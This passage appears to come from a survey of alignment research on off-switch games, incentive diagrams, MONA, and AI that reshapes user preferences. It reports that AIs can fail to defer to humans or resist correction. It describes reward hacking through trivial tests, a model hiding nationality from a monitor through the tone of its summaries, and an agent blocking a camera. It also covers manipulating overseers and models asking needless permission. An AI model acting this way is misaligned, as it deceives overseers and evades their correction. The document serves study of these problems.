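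Asking at every step also takes up people's time. In the first example, asking a faultless human raises the expected value by 2, so the AI will act alone if the time a question takes is worth more than 2. Freedman and Gleave think people would often want the AI to act alone. They describe a household robot that asks whether to shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a couch cushion. It would probably never do anything its owner objected to, but it would be almost useless.

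An AI that skips a question to save someone's time may still shut down when told to. The original off-switch game treats acting without asking and disabling the switch as the same move, so it can't represent this difference. The critics mainly worry about an AI that stops people from correcting it, so results about an AI that merely doesn't ask are weaker evidence for their charge than they may seem.

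Freedman and Gleave conclude that small, reasonable changes to the model can break strict corrigibility, so researchers shouldn't assume that proofs about it will hold for real systems. They also suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. The AIs that failed their strict test typically paused for more information or became more cautious, and were unlikely to carry out the plan that had led the human to order a shutdown. Freedman and Gleave want researchers to define "sufficiently corrigible" behaviour and work out how much it reduces the risk of catastrophe.

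This description fits the 100-round example better than it fits human error. The AI that was 95% sure of itself kept going after the human first ordered it to stop. A looser standard would therefore have to specify how an AI should behave when it thinks an order is a mistake, which is the case the critics care about most.

In the comments, one reader thought a wrong model was a bigger problem than an irrational human, since an AI that knows exactly how people go wrong can still learn what they want from what they do. Gleave was not convinced that strict corrigibility is attainable or even desirable. He described CIRL and corrigibility as two extremes, the first aimed at maximising human reward and the second at never doing the wrong thing, even with a wrong model. He thought practical systems would need a bit of both, but that no good theory yet combined them. He also wrote that, as far as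 he knew, the researchers who developed CIRL had never believed it solved corrigibility under the assumptions Carey introduced.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

An AI powerful enough to be dangerous will probably know things its supervisors don't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. The human is rational, the two share a payoff, and both follow whichever pair of strategies gives the highest expected payoff.

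In one of their games, a person wants to delete some files, and the AI has obtained code for doing so. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern, but neither can tell the other. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
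|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks before running the code, the person learns nothing about the code from being asked. Someone with version 1.0 expects (3 − 5) / 2 = −1 from running it and refuses. Someone with version 2.0 expects (−1 + 5) / 2 = 2 and approves. The average payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

The AI can do better by asking only about modern code and running legacy code without asking. Asking less often makes a question more informative, because the person then knows that the code is modern. The person still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75, the best the two can do.

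This leaves nobody worse off, because the payoff changes only for legacy code on version 1.0, where the person now gets 3 instead of 0. With version 2.0, they would have approved the legacy code anyway.

Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer to a rational human who knows everything it knows, even if neither knows the full situation. If the AI knows everything the human knows, it never needs to ask. The AI does not always ask more often as the human learns more, as a second game shows. That game has three versions of the operating system and two types of code, with all six combinations equally likely.

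| Operating system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, they approve on 2.0 and refuse on 1.0 and 1.1, where running the code would lose on average. The AI does best by always asking, for an average payoff of 1. If the person sees the whole number, they can refuse on 1.0 and approve on 1.1, which is right for code B but wrong for code A. The AI therefore asks about code B but runs code A without asking, which raises the average to 4/3. If it still asked every time, the average would be 7/6.

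In another of their games, the AI defers less often after losing some of its own information. It can also defer less often when it is able to tell the human slightly more. In one family of games, the AI can observe three situations, two of them rare but with high stakes. If it can't send messages, it always defers. If it can send either of two messages, it uses them to tell the human which of the rare situations they are in, and acts alone in the common one. The common situation can be made as likely as one wants, so a single extra message can turn an AI that always defers into one that almost never does. If the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, it can go back to always deferring.

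In all these games, giving either side more information or letting it say more never lowers the best achievable payoff, although the AI may ask less often. So if an AI's model of a person's interests is right, how often it defers is a poor measure of how well it serves them.

People may also fail to notice what a question implies. Garber and colleagues consider a human who decides based on what they can see, without thinking about why the AI asked. Giving such a person more information can lower the payoff, so the AI could have a reason to keep them less informed. The person might well object, even if they gained from it on average.

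Garber and colleagues ask why it matters that an AI avoids shutdown when this maximises the human's payoff. They answer that understanding the incentive is useful whether or not shutdown would be good, and that the payoff in the model may not capture everything the human cares about. The second answer is a better reason to worry, but it reintroduces an error in the AI's understanding of human values. They also leave open how often situations like their examples arise in the real world.

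AAAI published the paper, by Garber and colleagues including Russell, in 2025. It shows that the conclusion of the original theorem, which Russell also helped prove, can fail even when the human is rational. Its publication is more evidence against the historical charge.

### A case in which the human is harmed

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot about to take an item from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show that a bracket will give way and the stack will fall into the aisle. The operator can't see this and puts the chance of such a hazard at 30%. To the operator, a safe grasp is worth 430 and a hazardous one −840.

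The operator therefore expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 from letting the robot continue, and would let it continue even if it asked. Asking would lose 100 and change nothing, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack falls. If the operator understood that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, they would stop it and lose 100 instead of 840. Tong shows that repeated play can bring the operator closer to this understanding, as they see the results of bad grasps or learn what the robot's questions mean.

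Here the robot's failure to ask does accompany harm to the human, but the robot isn't resisting correction, since the operator wouldn't have corrected it. The harm also depends on the game's rule that the robot can only go ahead or ask. If it could drop its plan, as the AI in the off-switch game can, it might avoid the accident without help. The remedy is to improve communication rather than change the robot's goal.

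### What the theorem asks of the AI's reasoning

An AI that knows what people value may also fail to defer because of how it makes decisions. Neth explains that the conditions he found in the proof might not hold, because designers might have good reasons not to build an AI that maximises expected utility. They might want it to give special weight to worst cases, as many people do, or to avoid assigning precise probabilities when it has too little information. Both kinds of AI sometimes prefer not to learn something, even when learning it would take no time or resources.

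When the human can make mistakes, an AI that focuses on worst cases avoids information because it might be misleading. In the original game the human never errs, so even a very cautious AI can safely ask.

In the example at the start of this section, an AI that judged each option only by its worst possible outcome would switch itself off, because that is the only option that can't lose 20. People would go without its help but wouldn't be in danger from it. The same caution could be harmful where doing nothing is the most dangerous option, because the AI might then act without asking, to avoid the risk that a human would mistakenly veto the action.

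Neth also doubts that an AI would be certain to update by Bayes' rule, because exact Bayesian reasoning is in general too demanding for any computer, and even approximating it can be. An advanced AI would also realise that it is a physical system whose reasoning can go wrong. If it gives any probability to updating incorrectly, it will do better in some situation to reject free information. How much this matters depends on what deferring involves. The AI has to draw a conclusion from the human's answer if it hears the answer and then decides for itself, but not if a veto stops the action automatically.

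Neth's most practical concern is that people's answers may be unreliable. An AI might mishear them, or they might lie or deceive themselves about what they want. In the hotel example, when the assistant Rob put the value of booking between −10 and 90, he expected 40 from booking and only 0.5 more from asking a perfectly reliable Alice. If her answer is misleading with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so Rob stops deferring once e is above about 1.2%.

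If Rob instead thought the value was between −40 and 60, by the same calculation he would keep deferring until e reached about 31%. The more confident an AI is, the less error it tolerates, and for any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident AI won't defer.

Rob may still be willing to listen. Neth calculates that if 2% of Alice's answers are misleading, deferring to her is worth slightly less than 40. Hearing her answer and then deciding is worth exactly 40, because Rob will book the hotel whatever she says. The theorem's link between wanting information and accepting a veto therefore no longer holds, and Neth calls the remaining incentive to listen "cold comfort".

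Whether Rob's refusal to defer hurts Alice depends on how accurate his prior is. If his range is right, booking without asking leaves her about 0.3 better off on average than deferring would. If the true range is −40 to 60, booking gives her 10 on average, while deferring, with the same 2% of misleading answers, would have given her about 17.5, so Rob's mistaken confidence leaves her about 7.5 worse off. Neth makes the same point without numbers, saying that ignoring people may be reasonable with a good prior but can look really bad with a strange one.

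The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences exactly, because an uncertain AI would let people correct it. If people's answers can mislead the AI, designers also have to get its prior right, and Neth sees no reason to think this is easier than specifying the right reward function.

He argues that even if an AI deferred to people nearly all the time, a single exception could do serious harm if the AI can change the world irreversibly. He adapts an example from Russell in which a plan to stop climate change permanently turns the sky orange. An AI that was quite confident in the plan, and thought people's answers slightly unreliable, might carry it out without asking. He also doubts that such failures would be rare, since people often give misleading signals about what they want.

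The orange sky example comes closer to what the critics allege than any game in which the AI's probabilities are right. But the AI does harm only if its confidence is misplaced, and Neth doesn't estimate how likely that is. He asks defenders of CIRL to argue that real AIs would meet the theorem's conditions, and describes a dilemma for anyone who wants a proof. Strong assumptions yield interesting guarantees that may not apply to real AIs, while weak ones cover more AIs but prove little. He says some assumptions may avoid both problems, but people know too little about future AIs to tell.

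## Must the agent's structure be known before an incentive diagram can be drawn?

Neth objects that people know too little about future AIs to say whether they will meet the off-switch theorem's conditions. The same objection applies to incentive diagrams. An analyst who uses the path rule to show that a system has no reason to influence something must already know what the system decides, what it is trying to achieve and how its decisions affect the world. Someone who programmed a delivery robot by hand can look these things up, but some of them may be unknown if the robot runs on a trained network.

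### What the incentive theorems assume

The theorems that Everitt and colleagues proved depend on four conditions:

- The arrows show the true causes and effects. If an outside factor influences two of the variables, the analyst has to include it as well.
- The analyst has labelled the decision and the utility correctly.
- The agent makes a single decision. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the decision can be the choice of a whole policy.
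- The agent follows an optimal policy, meaning one that maximises its expected utility.

Even under these conditions, a path shows only that an incentive is possible, although the absence of a path rules one out. Suppose the delivery robot from the earlier example gets a bigger battery, which leaves charge for 20 deliveries after the flat route and 16 after the hilly one. It now takes the hilly route and makes the 12 deliveries it has time for. Extra charge wouldn't change that, so the incentive is gone even though the graph, including the path through the battery, is the same.

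Everitt and colleagues also worked out what an agent has a reason to respond to. An optimal agent can ignore an observation that gives it no useful information about its utility. Suppose that pressing a robot's stop button sends a request but doesn't cut the power, and that a press carries no information about the deliveries the robot can make. A robot whose only objective is to make deliveries can then ignore the button. Designers who want it to respond have to change its objective or what the button does.

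### Why a trained network may not fit the diagram

Both rules depend on what the analyst puts in the utility node, and a network's learned goal may differ from the reward it was trained on. Suppose that in training, someone always opened a door just before the robot delivered a parcel, and the network learned to get people to open their doors. Because noise brings people to their doors, a graph with this learned goal in the utility node has a path from the route, through the noise, to the goal, so the robot may have a reason to be noisy. The engineers' graph has deliveries in the utility node and no such path, so the path rule would wrongly exclude that incentive.

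The decision can also be hard to identify. A language model produces text one fragment at a time, but it might in effect be choosing a word, a whole message or a plan for the week.

Incentive diagrams are also harder to apply to an agent that can rewrite its own code, start copies of itself or get someone to change its objective, because the graph stays fixed while the agent changes. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to express changing causal relationships in a causal diagram, and that the analyst must know the relationships beforehand. They think it helps that many of these relationships follow directly from how people designed the agent and its objective. That is true of the reward in a training program, but much less so of a goal the network learned during training.

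### Finding the agent by experiment

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues tried to replace the analyst's assumptions with experiments. Tom Everitt, the first author of the incentive theorems, was a co-author. They define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is just the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

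In their smallest example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3.

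Suppose an experimenter doesn't know what the mouse wants and records three variables: its choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Behind each variable is a mechanism, the rule that determines it. The mechanisms here are the mouse's way of choosing, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual place of the cheese. The experimenter then does the following:

1. Change one variable or mechanism while holding all but one of the others fixed, and see whether the remaining one changes. Repeat this for every pair, and draw an arrow wherever there is an effect.
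2. Where the mouse's way of choosing responds to another variable's mechanism, cut that variable off from everything it affects. If the mouse still responds, it may value the variable for its own sake.
3. Cut the mouse's choice off from everything it affects. If the mouse then stops responding, it had been responding because of the consequences of its choice.
4. Label a variable that passes both tests as a utility and the choice that responds to it as a decision.

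| Experiment | What the mouse does |
|---|---|
| Original set-up | Goes right |
| The ice sends it the wrong way 75% of the time | Switches to left |
| The cheese is on the left 90% of the time | Switches to left |
| Its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, and the ice changes | Doesn't adapt |
| Its choice no longer affects its position, and the cheese moves | Doesn't adapt |

The mouse's choice is therefore a decision, and the cheese is its goal. The mouse's position is only a means to that goal, because the mouse stops caring about the ice once its position has no effect on the cheese.

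Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. For instance, the agent must respond optimally to every change and must not switch between equally good policies for no reason. The experimenter must also be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any way they like. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure still finds the decisions but may also label other variables as decisions.

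### What access the experiments demand

Even the mouse example can require many tests. Its three variables and three mechanisms make 30 ordered pairs, and the basic procedure may have to test each pair under every combination of the other four. With 100 variables and their mechanisms, there would be 39,800 pairs. Faster methods of causal discovery could reduce the number of experiments, but the mouse would still need enough trials to learn about each change before anyone could record how it now chooses.

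A trained network with fixed weights usually can't learn about the change. Kenton and colleagues compare it to a thermostat, which would not adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. They therefore count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. Likewise, they count the system that trains a policy as an agent, but generally not the trained policy by itself. To run the experiments on such a system, researchers would have to retrain the policy in each altered environment.

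Retraining may hide the problem the critics are worried about, because it identifies the goal that training selects for, which may not be the goal that a particular network learned. The agent that kept going to the coin's old spot after researchers moved the coin was pursuing a location. If they had trained a new agent with the coin moved, it would probably have learned to go to the new position, and the procedure would have labeled the coin, or the reward for it, as the goal.

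Some systems can adapt without retraining. Kenton and colleagues note that people can be told that their actions now have different consequences. Researchers could try the same with a language model by describing the change in its prompt. But a capable model might recognise the description as a test and behave differently as a result.

The procedure also needs a list of variables to start from. If the experimenter had not recorded the cheese, they would have labelled the mouse's position as its goal and concluded that it liked the right-hand square. Kenton and colleagues recommend choosing variables that matter to the analysis and that someone can clearly measure and change. This is reasonable advice for posts, clicks and camera images, but it is hard to follow inside a network, where nobody may know which combination of millions of numbers corresponds to something the system pursues.

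Assistance games break one of the five assumptions. The human and the robot share a utility, so the procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues hope to correct this. The procedure also fails to detect decisions that benefit an agent only by changing how another agent behaves, such as threats.

Experiments can also reveal an agent's beliefs about the world. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) gives an algorithm that mixes two versions of an environment in varying proportions and finds the point at which an agent changes its choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the flat route always gives the delivery robot 6 deliveries. The hilly route gives 10 when open and none when blocked, and it is always open in dry weather. The robot switches to the flat route when the chance of rain reaches 50%. The two routes must then be equally good, so 0.5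 × 10 + 0.5 × 10z = 6, where z is the chance that the hilly route is open in rain. The robot therefore acts as if z is 0.2. This works only if the researchers know what the robot values, because the algorithm takes the utility function as an input. If the robot cared about something other than deliveries, they would calculate the wrong belief.

### When experts draw the wrong diagram

Kenton and colleagues used their method to check diagrams that other researchers had drawn, including Everitt and colleagues' diagram of the proposal to reward a recommender system for the clicks that a separate model of the user predicts. If developers train that model on records of how people behaved after seeing recommendations, its predictions will reflect how recommendations change people. The recommender's best policy will then depend on how easily it can influence people, which Kenton and colleagues interpret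 as the recommender trying to influence them.

Everitt and colleagues required predictions about the original user, but the diagram looks the same whether or not the model provides them. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the path rule is reliable only if the mechanism of every non-decision variable is independent of the other mechanisms. This condition concerns the arrows between mechanisms, which an ordinary incentive diagram doesn't show.

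Paul Christiano had privately raised another example in 2019, about a common design for reinforcement learning. One part of the system, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another, the actor, takes the action that the critic rates highest. The critic's objective is to make accurate predictions, not to earn reward. An analyst might reasonably draw a diagram in which the critic is the only agent. The path rule would then imply that the system has no incentive to influence the world or its reward, even though it steers the world towards reward.

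The error disappears if the analyst treats the actor as an agent too, but then the single-agent rule no longer applies. It also disappears in a coarser diagram that treats the two parts as one agent. Kenton and colleagues correctly present this as a mistake their experiments would have prevented. The example also shows that a safety conclusion can depend on where someone draws the boundary of the agent, even when the system's code is completely known.

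### A training method based on the path rule

The path rule is easier to apply to a training objective, because engineers write the objective themselves. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) uses the rule to analyse a training method designed to prevent reward hacking, which is when an AI earns a high reward by doing something its designers wouldn't want.

MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, targets hacks that take several steps, since an overseer may see nothing wrong with any single step. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for the rewards that come later, so it can reinforce an early step that sets up a later hack. MONA credits an action only with the reward for its own step. To keep the AI from being uselessly short-sighted, that reward includes an overseer's judgement of how helpful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer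 must make this judgement without seeing what the action leads to.

In the diagram for ordinary training, paths run from each action through later states to later rewards, so the agent has an incentive to control all those states and rewards. In MONA's diagram, only the reward and approval for the current step count as utility. Farquhar and colleagues use the path rule to prove that the agent has an incentive to control its current reward, its approval and the immediate result of its action, but no later state or reward. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

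MONA was tested on three tasks. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then earned reward for writing code that passed them. Another model checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. After ordinary training, the model answered a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, with an already sorted list. Its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA-trained model wrote code that sorted the list. Overall, it earned less reward in training than the other model but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

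The second task was to summarise a loan application and then accept or reject it using only the summary. In the invented data, the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while cash flow gave the right answer only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for an incorrect one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, compared with 1 for a model that used it perfectly.

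With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants. It scored well above 0.4 without alerting the monitor. Its performance fell sharply when Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in an application. The MONA-trained model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the same change did not affect its performance.

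They also once reversed the monitor's reward by accident, so that it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way still hid it. They suspect that this model already tended not to mention nationality, and that this tendency shaped what it learned. The result fits the objection to inferring a network's goal from its training objective, since even reversing part of the objective made little difference here.

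The third task, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. It earns a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. Even if this takes 20 extra steps, the agent loses only 0.2 and gains 1.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated success rates from the original researchers' released data. Heath also ran short trials in which MONA's approval came from a trained classifier instead of an exact calculation of which actions were helpful.

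| Outcome | Ordinary training | MONA, exact approval | MONA, best trained approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hacks the reward | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Agent does the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The last column is weak evidence about the method. Heath's best run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so the agent probably didn't have time to learn much, and it avoided the hack mostly because it failed at the task.

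MONA also depends on the overseer not basing approval on outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision a fixed copy of a model made after reading the agent's summary. The agent learned to sway that model through the summary's tone, and reward hacking returned. But ignoring outcomes means an overseer can't reward a brilliant plan they don't understand, such as the AlphaGo move that baffled expert Go players. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and proposed it for much more capable ones.

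The theorem is about what training rewards, and the MONA paper acknowledges that the theorem doesn't guarantee that the trained agent will avoid multi-step hacks. The agent may come across one by accident, or it may have goals from elsewhere in its training. The experiments give some reason to think that removing the incentive works anyway. In Camera Dropbox, an agent that at first always hacked the reward stopped doing so under MONA. But the agent had learned to hack because hacking was rewarded, so the test doesn't show what would happen to a goal acquired in some other way.

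The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, published the paper by Farquhar and colleagues with an appendix section headed "No Guarantees". The reviewers evidently did not require a theorem that covers the trained system.

### Diagrams drawn by language models

If people can't draw a diagram of a language model's incentives, the model might be able to. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), Hahm, Jin and colleagues tried a version of this by asking language models to draw an influence diagram of a task before starting it. The diagram had nodes for the available choices, outside factors, and objectives such as being helpful and being safe. The model then read its diagram as part of its instructions and could revise it after each step.

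On a benchmark of 4,050 requests to run or write harmful code, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 30.8% with an ordinary safety prompt and 46.9% with the diagram. The attack success rate fell from 54.2% to 41.8%. On a separate test with mobile phones, some models completed up to 14% fewer harmless tasks, mainly because they asked for permission before reading text messages.

The diagram seems to help a model reason about consequences, but it describes the task, not the network. The automatic check only detects errors of form, such as loops or disconnected nodes, so it can pass a diagram with a missing or reversed arrow. Nothing checks that the model pursues the objectives in its diagram, so a model with a different goal could write "safety" in the utility node and still act on that goal.

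There is also some evidence that describing an incentive to a model does not always change what it does. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, gave two language models 60 tasks in 240 runs and found that describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on how often they succeeded. The experiment was small, so a larger one might find an effect, and it measured success at tasks rather than the models' goals.

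### Agents that change themselves

An analyst can include some kinds of self-change in a fixed graph. If the delivery robot can install new route-planning software, the analyst can add a node for tomorrow's software, with an arrow into it from the robot's decision and an arrow from it to the robot's deliveries. The path rule then correctly shows that the robot may have a reason to change the software. Everitt and colleagues treat an AI's objective the same way. Russell has suggested that an advanced AI would try to manipulate its objective function or its human overseer to obtain reward, and Everitt and colleagues describe this as an instrumental control incentive on the objective or on the overseer's behaviour.

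This works for changes that the analyst has thought of. If the robot finds a way to alter the scheduling system that nobody included, the graph lacks that path, and an analyst who applies the path rule will be falsely reassured. If the robot starts copies of itself, the analyst has to decide, as with the actor and the critic, whether they are one agent or several, and the answer can change which incentives the diagram shows. The experiments by Kenton and colleagues could help if researchers could repeat them after each change, but by then a dangerous system might already have used its new abilities.

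The objection is therefore weakest for a training objective, where engineers know the reward and can check many of the arrows, and strongest for a finished network that may have learned another goal or can change itself. An analyst could partly address the objection by replacing the training reward in the utility node with estimates of what the network values, like those from Brown and Young's maze experiments. A missing path would then rule out incentives that come from the estimated goals, but not those from a goal the researchers hadn't thought to test.

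## Preferences that change, and AIs that change them

The recommender system that Everitt and colleagues analysed can earn more clicks by changing what its users like. CIRL can't represent this, because θ stays the same whatever the AI does. Researchers in both assistance games and incentive diagrams have tried to account for preferences that an AI can change.

Suppose an AI chooses what a user sees in each of ten rounds. The user values a round of news at 1 and a round of outrage at 0.5, but after two rounds of outrage, the user permanently values each further round of it at 2.

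| Feed | By the user's first tastes | By the tastes of the moment | By the changed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| News every round | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Outrage every round | 5 | 17 | 20 |

The 17 is the sum of two rounds at 0.5 and eight at 2. An AI that maximises the user's satisfaction as they experience it will therefore choose outrage.

An off switch wouldn't prevent this. In the first two rounds, the user would rather see outrage than nothing, and from the third round on, they prefer it to news. So they could answer every question truthfully and never stop the AI.

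### Steering the evidence

In a forum exchange with Rohin Shah, Stuart Armstrong argued that an AI could also influence the evidence it gets about what people want. His example is an AI that doesn't know whether people want cake or death and goes by what they say. Death is easier to produce, so the AI does better if it can trick or bribe people into saying "death".

Shah had argued that an optimal AI in an assistance game would not rig its evidence like this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people are equally likely to want cake or death. Cake is worth 6 if they want it, death is worth 10 if they want it, and a wrong choice is worth −100. Asking honestly has an expected value of (6 + 10) / 2 = 8. An AI that forces people to say "death" and takes the answer at face value expects 10. But a Bayesian AI would not update on the forced answer, because it would have heard the same answer either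 way, so its probabilities stay at one half. Acting on that answer then has an expected value of (10 − 100) / 2 = −45, so the AI asks honestly.

Armstrong agreed that an AI can't rig what is beyond its influence, but he thought the reward function could still produce similar behaviour. For example, patients may want an operation only if they consent to it. An AI that knows the operation would help them has a reason to talk them into consenting, even if it reasons perfectly about θ.

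He also considered an AI that learns that people say no when asked if they want heroin, but say yes if they are given it first. CIRL assumes that people know their own reward function, so the AI must find one fixed function that explains both answers. One candidate is that people want heroin if they receive it before anyone asks, and otherwise don't. An AI that found this plausible might conclude that it should give people heroin without asking.

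People in an assistance game can warn the AI never to do this, which Armstrong thought made CIRL slightly safer than inferring rewards from observation alone. But a superintelligent AI could predict the warning along with everything else they might say. Its behavior would then depend on its designers' assumptions about how words and actions reflect preferences.

Those assumptions would have to cover people who learn to like new things. Armstrong imagined someone who feels sick at the thought of strawberries but would come to love them after a few tries. It seems fine for an AI to gently encourage this person to try strawberries, but not to force heroin on them. It would also be wrong to stop their tastes from ever changing. Shah replied that his point had been only about rigging when the prior is fixed. He described people learning new preferences as "a challenge that assistance games don't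 even come close to addressing".

More recent theory only partly relaxes the assumption of a fixed θ. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, the human's preference can differ from round to round, but the whole sequence must be set before play begins. An appendix shows why, using a game in which the human has one of three preferences but only two signals to convey it, and the pair score a point when the assistant identifies it. An adversary who has watched them play can always pick a preference that the assistant has at most an even chance of identifying. Some fixed pair of strategies would have been right at least two-thirds of the time, so the learners fall behind it by at least a sixth of a point per round on average, however long they play. This is a worst case, since real tastes don't change in the most damaging way possible, but the paper's guarantees don't cover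 an assistant whose actions change what people want.

### A model in which θ can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption altogether. Its model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, has sets of world states, actions and possible values of θ. Each θ stands for a person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and has its own reward function. A transition rule gives the probabilities of the next state and the next θ, given the current state and θ and the AI's action.

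The model doesn't specify which reward function the AI should maximise. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every θ the person could reach. The news feed is one such case, because the person's first tastes favour news and their changed tastes favour outrage. Treating θ as another part of the world state doesn't help, because someone still has to decide which θ to use to evaluate each step.

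They compare eight possible objectives, including two of their own. The table applies each to the news feed, assuming that the user's tastes would not change without the AI and that having no feed is worth 0.

| Objective | Whose tastes count | Feed chosen | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | Outrage | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | Outrage | Ignores any objections people had before they changed |
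| Initial reward | The user's at the start | News | Can lock in old tastes |
| Natural shifts | Those the user would have had without the AI | News | Gives no credit for helping people improve their preferences |
| Constrained real-time | The user's at each moment, but the AI must not alter how they develop | News | May leave the AI almost nothing it can do |
| Myopic | The user's now, for one round at a time | News | Ignores later harm |
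| Privileged | One set chosen by the designers | Depends on the set | Designers must decide which tastes are right |
| ParetoUD | Every set the user could reach | Either | Often allows only inaction |

Six of the objectives can lead to news here, but each fails in other cases. Maximising initial reward would give more outrage to a user who already loved it, even if they later tired of it. It also doesn't remove the incentive to change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that maximises reward as measured by his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although by then he rates every step at −10.

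The myopic objective works for the news feed because outrage takes several rounds to yield more reward than news. Over H rounds, outrage is worth 2H − 3 and news is worth H, measured by the user's tastes in each round, so outrage is better only when the AI plans for at least four rounds. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two sets of tastes and a permanent change. If the average reward in the long run is higher after the change, an AI maximising real-time reward will cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. But a short horizon can favour clickbait, which earns reward immediately and erodes users' trust later. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

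ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. It accepts a policy only if every reachable θ rates it at least as highly as inaction, and if no other acceptable policy is better for one θ and at least as good for the rest. In the paper's main example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which he hates in advance and welcomes afterwards, so ParetoUD allows only inaction. With the news feed, ParetoUD is too permissive. Both feeds score higher than no feed under either set of tastes, so it allows ten rounds of outrage. If the user had first valued outrage at −0.5, it would still allow six rounds of outrage alongside four of news.

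We can't tell from the numbers alone which change is acceptable. If the feed offered opera instead of outrage, the same table would describe someone learning to love opera, and many people would want the AI to teach them. Carroll and colleagues find that the same influence can look desirable when the same mathematical structure is given a different story.

They also assume that the AI knows every reward function and exactly how its actions change people, so a better model would not fix this difficulty, though it would fix Carey's sign error. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes the related point that serving the preferences people would have if they were better informed deals with mistaken beliefs but leaves open how to help someone whose informed preferences change.

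Carroll and colleagues compare some of these objectives to current practice. Training recommender systems by reinforcement learning most resembles maximising real-time reward. Standard training on human ratings most resembles maximising final reward, since a rater judges a reply after reading it and the reply can influence the rating. Despite their results, they remain cautiously optimistic, because people can generally help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

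### Cutting one path

Designers could try to remove an AI's incentive to change a user's tastes, instead of deciding which tastes the user should have. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) use incentive diagrams to do this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to harm it deliberately. In their recommender example, they treat a user's preferences as delicate but not the user's loyalty to the site, because they see nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service.

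In the diagram, one path runs from the AI's action straight to clicks and another runs through the user's tastes. The method cuts the second by removing the arrows into those tastes from the action and from anything else the action affects. In training, it works like this:

1. The designers choose a default action or policy, such as showing news.
2. They estimate how the user's tastes would develop under that default.
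3. They score each possible action by the reward it would earn if the tastes developed that way, whatever the action would really do to them.

Ordinary training maximises U(a, Z(a)), where Z(a) is the user's tastes after action a. The path-specific objective replaces Z(a) with Z(d), the user's tastes after the default action d. With news as the default, outrage is worth 0.5 in each of the ten rounds, for a total of 5, so the AI chooses news.

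Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea on an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream. A long route is worth 1 and a short one is worth 10, but a person is standing on the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and gets 10. With the path-specific objective, the agent values each move as if the person stayed put, so it takes the long route. When they made this agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short route. They think this flexibility is often desirable, though the objective also gives the agent no reason to help the person out of the water.

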